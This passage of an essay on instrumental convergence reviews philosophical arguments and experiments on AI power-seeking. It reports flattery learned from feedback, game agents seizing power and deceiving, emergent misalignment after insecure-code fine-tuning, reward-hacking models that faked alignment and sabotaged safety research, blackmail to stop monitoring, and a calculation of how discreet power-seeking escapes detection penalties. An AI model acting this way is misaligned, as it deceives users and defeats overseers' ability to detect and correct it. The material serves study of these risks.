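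CoinRun supports his general point, though it involved no scheming. The agent still avoided obstacles in new levels, so it had not overfitted in the usual sense, but it ran past the coin. A bias can be strong enough to rule out the vast majority of useless functions without determining whether the agent learns the intended goal or an unintended one.

Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that "generalize the way humans want", because otherwise it would not be economically useful. One commenter replied that the biases have no special connection with what humans want. When a model generalizes badly, developers guess what was missing from the data, collect more varied examples and train again. Models that reach customers have been through this process, which corrects the failures that somebody notices.

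The addition example also shows that training can make some outcomes enormously more likely than others. When the probabilities are that unequal, even if most possible goals favour power, the chance that training produces one of them could be almost anything. Counting goals therefore doesn't help estimate that chance, which depends on whether training is biased towards or away from goals that favour power.

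Belrose and Pope offer some evidence about its direction. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape. Modern deep networks also work somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would be poorly suited to long chains of if-then reasoning.

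These considerations are more relevant than any count, but they describe tendencies, which training can overcome. Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model, to play two characters, and it learned to answer or refuse the same question according to a single label. Network depth also limits models less when they write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain of reasoning over many steps.

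### Simple goals and useful resources

Training plausibly favours simplicity, and some people think this favours schemers, because a schemer can have any goal, including a very simple one. Belrose and Pope answered with another parody, in which an overfitting network is simple because it can give the same output to every new problem. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a quite different rule doesn't seem simple. He is right about this, since the program would need the original rule, the new rule and a test for when to switch.

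In a later review of Belrose and Pope's post, a commenter argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and if nothing fills the gap, whatever happens to be in memory becomes the goal. If a model has about a million concepts that could fill the gap, naming one takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly over a million. Programs that leave the gap open are then about a million times as common as programs that specify helpfulness, and nearly all the resulting goals are unintended.

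Odds of a million to one are a small obstacle for training, since 20 useful steps would overcome them at Carlsmith's rate of one bit per step. He expects the advantage of simple goals to be small too, because schemers and honest models both need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values. A schemer gains simplicity only through which concept it uses as its goal. He guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do substantially outweighs this gain.

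Carlsmith notes that simplicity, measured as the length of the shortest program for a task, also depends on the programming language, and that theorists often ignore this because it only adds a constant. When two goals differ by only around 20 bits, the constant can easily be larger than that difference. He therefore prefers to ask how many parameters a network needs to represent something, although he leaves open how to measure that.

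The same questions arise for agents that seek power without scheming. A developer might want an agent to increase sales in ways the owner would approve of. "Increase sales" is a simpler goal, and more money and staff always help to achieve it. If the agent has no concept of the owner's approval, the intended goal must list everything the agent must not do, and a bias towards simplicity counts against each addition. If the agent has the concept, the goal can refer to it once instead, which makes it only slightly more complex than "increase sales". Training examples in which the two goals conflict can then outweigh the remaining bias towards the simpler one.

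Simplicity doesn't always favor goals that involve gathering resources, either. The simplest function in the neuron example always outputs no, and an agent that does the equivalent gathers nothing. Developers reject that agent because it is useless, so the relevant comparison is among goals that earn reward. Which of those a network learns depends largely on the concepts it has when training with rewards begins. A language model has by then learned from human text, which contains a great deal about what people mean and approve of. The CoinRun agent had no information about what its developers meant, so it could hardly have learned to pursue that instead of going right.

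## Philosophers on randomly chosen desires, 2023–2026

Belrose and Pope refused to treat an AI's goal as a random draw. In *Instrumental divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument. He sets aside the objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing, though he calls it a fair concern. Even assuming a random draw, he finds that most of Bostrom's list of instrumental goals doesn't follow.

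### An agent with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. He represents them by a number D(W) for each world W, where a world is a complete way that history might go. If P(W | A) is the probability that action A leads to world W, Sia picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = the sum over all worlds of P(W | A) × D(W)

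The power-seeking theorems assign a reward to each state and add up the rewards along the way. Gallow assigns a single number to the whole history, including the choices made by Sia, his hypothetical AI, so she can care about an action for its own sake. If she loves calculating digits of π, for example, she may not want to take over the world because doing so would interrupt her calculations.

He counts her desires as randomly sampled if our beliefs about D meet three conditions:

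- we expect every world to satisfy her desires to the same degree, μ
- for each world, a value above μ is exactly as likely as a value the same distance below it
- learning how much she values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values the others

An action is "convergent", in a deliberately weak sense, if Sia picks it from n available actions with probability above 1/n.

In a one-off choice between two actions, A and B, neither can be convergent. For every Sia who prefers A to B, there is an equally likely Sia whose values are the same distance from μ in the opposite direction, and who prefers B to A. Biases appear only when there are more than two actions or when Sia has further choices to make later.

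The first bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action leads to a known world, while each of two others leads to one of two different worlds with equal probability. If the values of all five worlds come from the same normal distribution, the average of two values is less likely to be extreme than a single value, so each uncertain action is less likely to be the best or the worst option. Sia picks the certain action about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent of the time. Gallow proves that this effect is limited, since Sia picks each of n actions with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three actions.

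The second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Sia can keep them and choose between a and b later, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Keeping them gets her whichever of two worlds she now values more, while changing them gets her a third world. When all three values come from the same distribution, she prefers to keep her desires two times in three. This result assumes that she judges a change of desires by the desires she has when she makes the choice. Gallow expects the same mechanism to apply to many other decisions, though not all. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even goal preservation's place on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

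The third bias is towards choices that allow for more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait. If there are five prizes and she values them independently, the first has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she has a four in five chance of waiting on the first day.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show how this differs from a preference for survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Suppose there are at most two rounds, her desires are normally distributed, and she correctly predicts what she would do in the second round. She then plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time. Playing can lead to another choice, and the worlds in which she dies get their values from the same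 distribution as all the others, so a random Sia is as likely to welcome her own death as to mind it.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. He thinks enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what she will choose once she is cleverer. His three biases also don't clearly favour getting rid of people. A world without humans might be easier to predict, but the result of trying to remove them would depend on how they responded, and other agents tend to present Sia with more choices.

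Even if a bias makes an action more likely, the action could still be very improbable. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. He says that learning more will require empirical work on the desires AI systems are likely to have.

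*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Gallow as an opponent of instrumental convergence but uses two of his biases, towards keeping desires and towards having more choices, as supporting evidence. Its own argument does not depend on desires being random. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, as with Russell's coffee robot, the agent will achieve it less well if shut down early. The argument recovers survival as an instrumental goal by assuming something about the agent's final goal, which is what Gallow thinks defenders of instrumental convergence have to do.

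### Whole plans and first steps

When Gallow posted a draft online in 2023, a commenter objected that he was comparing the wrong things. If Sia has to choose a long sequence of actions, any two sequences may be equally likely to be the better one, even though nearly all the best sequences begin the same way. The commenter's example compared a million small changes to the world with one step that improves technology followed by 999,999 larger changes.

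A smaller case works the same way. Sia is on a long straight road. She first chooses whether to walk one kilometre or cycle five, then whether to go left or right. She cares only about where she ends up. Each kilometre to the right is worth w to her, and w is as likely to be negative as positive.

| Plan | Final position | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Walk left | −1 | −w |
| Walk right | 1 | w |
| Cycle left | −5 | −5w |
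| Cycle right | 5 | 5w |

Each plan is better than any other plan half the time. For instance, walking right beats cycling right whenever w is negative. Yet the best of the four plans always begins with the bicycle. Gallow's biases don't explain this, since the outcome of every plan is certain and the bicycle gives Sia no more choices than walking does.

The example meets Gallow's first two conditions but breaks the third, independence. If we learn that Sia likes being five kilometres to the right, we also know that she likes being one kilometre to the right. If the four values were independent, each plan would be best a quarter of the time, and she would cycle only half the time. The commenter is right that comparing pairs of plans can hide a shared first step, but whether there is one depends on the independence condition. Several other commenters considered that condition unrealistic because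 an agent will usually give similar worlds similar values.

Gallow replied that there may be more plans that seek power, but that those plans are also less predictable, and that he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then proposed a version in which outcomes are certain and the number of actions never changes, as in the road example.

Dropping independence does not always favour the bicycle, though. If Sia cares about her distance from home, and is as likely to dislike distance as to like it, she walks half the time. The result depends on which features of the world she cares about, just as the count of designed rewards depended on their features. One commenter agreed with Gallow's conclusion but thought he should have rejected the random draw altogether. The commenter considered every distribution over goals arbitrary except the one that training produces.

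Tarsney does not assume independence. He assumes mainly that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as its rearrangements, and shows that this often doesn't settle which option an agent will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. A second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, and an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second. But both would be at least as well off with absolute power, the ability to guarantee any outcome, so the exact spread of goals has much less effect on an agent's choice when it has a good chance of getting that power. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the attempt would require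 a large sacrifice. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

### Rearranged values and motivational inertness

Unlike Gallow, Thorstad directly challenges the random draw in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He uses Turner and colleagues' map of two rooms and a shutdown state. His agent values shutdown at 3, each of the two inner states of the left room at 2, and each of the two inner states of the right room at 1. The starting state and the two entrances are worth 0. With these values, the agent shuts itself down.

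The agent goes right if the same numbers are arranged as (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3), and left if they are arranged as (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1). There are 1,680 different arrangements. For an agent that maximises its average reward, shutdown is the best option in 321 of them, ties for best in 149, and is worse than another option in the other 1,210, which is the majority the theorems predict.

Thorstad objects that the majority is "motivationally inert". The agent acts on the values it has, and the fact that they could be rearranged gives it no reason to do anything. In his 2024 paper, he made the related point that the agent's calculation already includes any uncertainty about its reward, so the rearrangements can't affect its choice a second time.

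He thinks the most natural way to read the count is as a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down could easily have had one of the other arrangements if its makers had designed it slightly differently or trained it in a slightly different environment. Since most of those arrangements would lead an agent to avoid shutdown, we should expect many of the agents we train to avoid it. But the model of Turner and colleagues doesn't represent training, so we can't use it to determine which values an agent could easily have had.

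Thorstad argues that some rearrangements of a person's values are remote possibilities. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. Thorstad accepts that some people may have had such values, but denies that he could easily have been one of them.

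Adding more crimes doesn't change this. If the possible outcomes are that he helps, robs, blackmails or murders her, with values of 1, −100, −150 and −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the outcomes make a crime the best option. With 99 crimes on the list, the share would be 99 per cent, but a longer list gives no reason to expect more crime.

This seems right as a criticism of inferring probabilities from the count, but the number of ways to go wrong can matter if each has its own chance of happening. If training could fail in a thousand ways, each with an independent probability of one in 10,000, at least one failure would occur in about 10 per cent of training runs. Thorstad's upbringing makes robbery, blackmail and murder all less likely, so their probabilities are not independent. His example assumes that training protects an AI system in the same general way, which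 is an empirical question.

A much smaller mistake than a complete swap can also lead to robbery. Suppose the old lady is carrying money that is worth 50 to the person who meets her. Someone who values the harm of robbery at −100 leaves her alone, but someone who underestimates that harm by a factor of ten, valuing it at −10, robs her even though they still think that robbery is bad and helping is good.

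Earlier in the paper, Thorstad describes two errors of this type. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. He grants that some misalignment is likely but says much of it could be harmless, as with a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. He says nobody has shown that errors will be large enough to cause catastrophe. The inertness argument doesn't show that they will be small, because it deals only with rearrangements.

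### Dreamland

Thorstad's other argument returns to Dreamland, the large harmless region that attracts most reward functions. A defender of the theorems could say that an agent would treat all the sheep-counting states there alike, but that reply gives up counting states. Thorstad therefore also considers a defender who accepts that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay. He argues that developers could then remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland.

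An agent is much less likely to prefer a larger set of states if it values all the states in that set equally. Suppose a patient agent has to choose between Dreamland, with 98 states, and a room with two. If all 100 states have independent values from the same distribution, the best one is in Dreamland 98 per cent of the time. If the agent instead values all the Dreamland states equally, the map is unchanged but there are in effect only three values to compare, so Dreamland has the highest a third of the time.

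Telling AI systems about Dreamland would probably not work as a safety measure, because Dreamland would have to attract the agent that developers actually trained. A robot that wants to deliver coffee gains nothing from counting sheep. Counting possible desires fails as a forecast for the same reason, since it ignores which desires the trained agent has.

The defence that an agent would treat the Dreamland states alike is stronger than Thorstad allows. Sheep-counting states resemble each other, but an agent's options outside Dreamland may differ in ways that matter for its goal. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants healthy patients would both regard Dreamland as a single outcome, in which the world goes on without them, and would see many different outcomes elsewhere. That could restore a majority against shutdown, but only if the goals are about the outside world and the agent's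 work makes a difference there. A defender would then be relying on what AI systems are likely to want. Even these agents may have little reason to stay on if people can do the work just as well or the goal is already achieved.

### How good training would have to be

Thorstad's argument about luck depends on training being good enough to make bad values a remote possibility, though he says it need not be perfect. In his view, an agent that learns well from a flawed but reasonably chosen environment should conclude that eliminating itself is better than disempowering humanity. He is optimistic about language models because he thinks they understand what people mean and so are less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

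Thorstad tested this on an example from Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to run medical trials. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent system whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect all humans with tumours, it refused and said its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. He also asked about collecting keys without opening chests, as the game agents of Langosco and colleagues had done. GPT-4o replied that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests.

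The answers are good evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan described to it. They count against Russell's picture of a machine that reads an instruction with no idea of what the speaker would object to. But the behaviour was hypothetical, and the question pointed to the flaw in each plan. The agents that collected useless keys had no rule to read and had learned only from rewards, in settings where keys were always worth having. In the 2026 grid experiment, useless objects that resembled its goals did distract a language-model agent, which suggests that a model can explain a mistake and still make it.

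Thorstad also notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have a reason not to say so. Such a system would give the same answer about tumours, so a refusal is limited evidence of what a system wants. In his 2024 paper, he treated moral motivation as a separate question from moral understanding and said that a lack of motivation should be argued for rather than assumed. Arguments that rely on a system having moral motivation should meet the same standard.

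A pessimist would therefore ask for evidence about what systems do when power would help them. The tests would have to include long tasks in which money, access or avoiding shutdown makes success more likely and the system has no sign that anyone is watching. They would also have to vary how much the system stands to gain, since an agent that gives too little weight to harm may behave perfectly when the gain is small. How deployed agents behave on ordinary work is also relevant, though such work rarely offers much power.

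The amount of testing also matters. If a system never misbehaves in N independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of misbehaviour in such trials is below roughly 3/N. Three thousand clean trials would lower that limit to one in a thousand, which could still mean a thousand failures in a million uses. Thorstad replies, in effect, that pessimists are making a strong claim and so need a strong argument. Tarsney says they would need the premise that it is hard to be very sure before deployment that training has removed a default tendency. He doesn't defend that premise, and says it is unclear whether removing such tendencies will be hard.

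## What rewards and human feedback did to language models, 2022–2025

Tarsney left open how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of AI systems. Since 2022, researchers have tested this on language models by comparing them before and after human feedback or by training copies of one model in different ways. Step 3 of the objection suggests that feedback should move a model away from seeking power, since few people want an assistant that seeks it. In one of the earliest experiments, more feedback training instead shifted models' stated preferences toward seeking power.

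### Stated wishes and flattering answers

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used a language model to write test questions and put them to models that differed in size and in the amount of feedback training. Larger models, and models with more feedback training, expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals, both of which are on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite this result in support of instrumental convergence.

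A model whose test answers express a desire for resources may do nothing to get them, so such answers are weak evidence of how it would act. But the result shows that feedback can change models' answers about power in a direction their developers probably didn't intend.

The mathematics of feedback training helps to explain how this can happen. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers fit the scores so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). They then train the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give this as the standard objective. If training finds the exact optimum, the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

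π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one 62 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.5 in the scores. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model flattered once for every 99 blunt answers, the trained model flatters 60 per cent of the time. A mild preference among raters has become the model's usual behaviour.

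If raters have no preference between two answers, the formula leaves their odds where earlier training put them. Feedback that never touches on power would therefore leave a model's tendencies about power alone. (Real training stops short of the optimum, and a network can't adjust each answer separately, so in practice feedback on one subject affects others.)

Flattery is the best-documented case. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that human raters in one of Anthropic's datasets tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training against reward models sometimes made responses more agreeable but less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users too much.

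The effect of model size on flattery is less clear. Ngo and colleagues describe flattery as emerging in larger models. But Hong and colleagues (2025), as reported in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), measured it in longer conversations and found that feedback-style training amplified it, while greater size and training for reasoning reduced it.

So a known bias in the raters produced a predictable error, which OpenAI could reverse once people noticed it. That is unlike a random draw of goals, but it also means that a well-intentioned feedback process can steadily push a model in a direction nobody wanted.

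### Points and power in text games

In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied what agents do rather than what they say they want. Their MACHIAVELLI benchmark consists of 134 text games in which the player chooses how the story continues. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, with labels showing which choices involve deception, killing, theft and other harms. The benchmark uses "power" in its everyday sense and scores it by adding up an agent's physical power, money, influence over other characters' well-being and social standing.

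Ngo and colleagues report that the agents trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues later reran ten of the games in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025). They trained a separate agent for each game, with game points as the reward, and compared these agents with Llama 2 7B, a small language model not trained on the games. The language model read the scene and a list of achievements to aim for, then chose from the list of options. The scores for power and ethical violations are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

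| Agent | Share of available points | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 163.7 | 162.1 |
| Trained for points with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7% | 106.3 | 105.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8% | 101.0 | 103.6 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical instruction | 12.4% | 99.4 | 97.0 |

Pan and colleagues' artificial conscience is a language model that predicts whether an action is immoral, harms others or seeks power. If its score for an action exceeds a threshold, the training method subtracts a fixed amount from the value the agent assigns to that action. This is the safeguard term that LeCun proposed for Russell's coffee robot. It removed about 90 per cent of the extra power that the reward-trained agent had gained over random play, but only about 11 per cent of the extra points.

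In these games, power helped agents earn the designed reward, as the useful-goals reply predicts, but an agent could earn nearly as much with far less power. The conscience benefited from labels that people had made in advance for the relevant kinds of harm, and developers may not have such labels elsewhere.

Llama 2 7B's low power score is weak evidence of restraint, because the model won barely more points than an agent choosing at random. An agent that can't make progress towards the achievements has little opportunity to gain power on the way. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4 for their own language-model agents, so the later figures also can't be substituted for theirs.

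Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent unchanged and mixes its choices with those of a classifier that recognises one kind of harm. When the two had equal weight, the power score fell to 96.4, but the agent lost about 80 per cent of its extra points. The method could also be reversed to raise deception, killing and intended harm in the agents with a conscience almost to the level of agents trained without a conscience, as the earlier discussion of retargetability would suggest.

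### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The game agents sought power because it earned points. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can start to behave badly in areas its training never covered. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small dataset) to answer coding requests with insecure code. The users in the dataset hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

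They also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. The teaching dataset is the more informative control because it trained the model to write the same code as the original insecure dataset, so the difference in the model's other answers came from the reason given for writing it.

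Later experiments have reproduced the effect with other training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on medicine gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8 per cent of the time, one fine-tuned on finance 34.5 per cent, and one fine-tuned on sport 27.3 per cent. Each percentage is out of 1,344 answers.

Such percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent for the same set of answers, depending on the judge model and how they treated scores at the threshold. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88 per cent counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 per cent after training on scatological themes.

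A rate of a few per cent may therefore mean only that unusual training has eroded a model's earlier safety training. Rates near 30 per cent are harder to explain this way, although the models and judges were different. A fair comparison would train the same model on an equally strange but harmless dataset and use the same judge.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

The obvious remedy is to add good examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. For the teaching dataset, it was a remark about preparing material for a class.

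| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% benign conversation | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% benign conversation | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 benign examples | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

When even a tenth of the training data was benign, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but a quarter of its answers were still misaligned when the cue was present. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that mixing in benign data had fixed the misalignment. Training on benign examples afterwards worked much better, although misaligned answers were still about ten times as common with the cue as without it.

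The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When they changed a question about what to do on a boring road trip to ask about a boring fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

These results mostly measure hostility, dishonesty and bad advice, so they can't be read as rates of power-seeking, but they do show how models generalise from what they are trained on. As with CoinRun, an even draw from the policies that fit the training data would not produce such a consistent pattern. The models changed in a direction that people recognise as bad, perhaps because the data selected a malicious character already familiar from human text. The change also depended on the stated purpose of the code. Both findings support step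 3 of the objection, since training concentrated the outcome, though on something nobody would choose.

### Learning to cheat

In the work on insecure code, the researchers supplied the bad examples. Developers can produce such examples by accident when a task has a flawed reward, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in November 2025. They used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. Passing the tests this way is reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward by a route the developers did not intend.

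The models that learned to cheat also began to pretend to be aligned, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. After later feedback training, one model still misbehaved in some contexts.

The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried was inoculation prompting, which meant adding a statement to the models' instructions during training that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models went on cheating, but the cheating no longer led to broader misalignment.

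Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main findings with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. In runs where the model discovered cheating, it cheated nearly all the time by the end.

Two of Jose and Stastny's tests for misalignment involve power in the everyday sense. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In the other, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand the AI trading programme, and with it the model's influence, if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules. The model can fabricate this violation. Jose and Stastny averaged the rates of misconduct in these two tests with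 eight scores from simulated conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Without any remedy, the five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" in their prompts also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that had never cheated. In another replication, however, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

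When it does work, it is strong evidence for Turner's claim that a reward function does not specify a learned goal. The tests, the reward and the cheating were the same with and without the added sentence, but the models generalized differently. The two cases would be identical in a count of reward functions.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same idea before reinforcement learning began, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Every direct test indicated that the model had learned this view, and it defended the view when challenged. But in the four runs with these documents, its misalignment scores after it learned to cheat were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any of the five runs without them. If the documents had no effect, all four runs would score above the other five by chance only once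 in 126 times.

One possible explanation is that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it. Whatever the explanation, the model's stated beliefs poorly predicted how further training would change it.

Dubiński and colleagues found a weakness in inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction to do so, and later asked it unrelated questions. When the same instruction was present, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. Similar or opposite instructions had no such effect on the model trained on its own answers, a setup closer to reinforcement learning. This was supervised training on trivia, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic's models have the same weakness.

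### Rewards for correct answers

These experiments used deliberately flawed rewards. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead followed an ordinary training process through its stages. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers have released copies saved during training. After pretraining, the developers trained the model on example answers, then on comparisons between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

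At each stage, the model answered the same 76 questions from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, which covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception and similar behaviour. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested.

| Stage | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on comparisons | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
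| Final model | 11.8% |

The final model's figure was therefore well below its starting point. The figure for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family also fell, from 35.5 per cent after training on example answers to 22.4 per cent at the end of training.

In a question-by-question comparison of the first stage and the final model, 13 answers stopped showing the behaviour and three began to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. Training on comparisons added the behaviour to 18 answers and removed it from eight, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time under the same assumption. The evidence that the rate fell between the first stage and the final model is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on comparisons raised it, although a rise would fit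 what Perez and colleagues found. The figure for step 200 probably overstates the peak because it is the highest of 13 intermediate readings.

The results also depend on which model judges the answers. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of the final model's answers but only 55 per cent of those from step 200. Alparslan and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may be short for a model that reasons at length. If later versions reasoned for longer, the limit could have cut off some answers before they showed anything relevant.

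Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give little direct incentive to gather resources or avoid shutdown. If so, whether reinforcement learning leads to power-seeking depends partly on what it optimises, as the objection holds. The researchers caution that the model might only have become less likely to express power-seeking reasoning, and that their result doesn't show that models trained this way are safe.

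### Whether the errors are correctable

An optimist can point out that small, identifiable causes had large effects in these experiments. A penalty removed most of the power-seeking in text games, and one sentence could determine whether cheating spread. If training drew goals at random, such interventions would not work so consistently. Developers who understand the causes can in principle correct them, much as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

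That is a good argument against predicting goals by counting them, but a weaker reason for confidence in the models themselves, because somebody has to notice an error before it can be corrected. OpenAI's users could see the flattery, but the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data passed the ordinary test, and the model with synthetic beliefs gave reassuring answers until further training made it worse.

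Ngo and colleagues expect such hidden errors to become more common as models improve. Their starting point is that a reward is only a proxy for what its designers want. In one example, people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. Wang and colleagues make the same point about every current kind of reward. A reward model compresses human judgement into a single score, an AI judge adds its own biases, and an automatic test checks the answer but not how the model reached it, so a valid proof and an invented one can earn the same reward.

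None of this implies that the errors favour power. A reward that scores long answers too highly produces long answers. Ngo and colleagues expect errors that favour power partly for the reason given in Turner's dissertation, that gaining resources often goes along with success in training. They also argue that punishing power-seeking might not be enough, since power often leads to results that people reward, and punishment might only teach a model to seek power discreetly.

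A penalty for detected power-seeking can discourage blatant attempts while still leaving an incentive for discreet ones. Suppose gaining some unauthorised power adds g to the reward, supervisors detect it with probability d, and the penalty on detection is c. The expected gain is then g − dc, compared with 0 for making no attempt. With g = 1 and c = 5, a blatant attempt that supervisors detect 90% of the time has an expected gain of −3.5, while a discreet one that they detect 10% of the time has an expected gain of 0.5. The penalty would have to exceed 10 to make the discreet attempt worse than no attempt, and no penalty is large enough if supervisors never detect the attempt.

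A mild version of this occurred in the MACHIAVELLI games. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from killing and physical harm, deception and spying tended to increase. They think this is because deception is often a milder alternative to violence in the games. Choosing deception over violence may even be an improvement, but a supervisor who counted only violent acts would overestimate how much the agents had changed.

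The calculation treats blatant and discreet power-seeking as separate actions, each with its own reward, so it leaves out how learning about one affects the other. In the experiments on insecure code and cheating, models generalized across very different situations, apparently according to what the conduct meant. A model punished for blatant power-seeking might learn that seizing power is wrong and avoid the discreet version too. Or it might learn only that supervisors object to what they see, in which case it might still seek power discreetly, and a few undetected successes could then make it worse in other respects, as successful cheating did. Both lessons fit the same rewards and punishments, so which one a model learns depends partly on what it was like before the training.

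## What human text puts into a model, 2023–2026

A language model's human-data prior is the set of tendencies it gets from human text, before any reward applies. In step 3 of the objection, this prior is the first thing that narrows the range of goals, and some optimists think it narrows it to goals close to our own.

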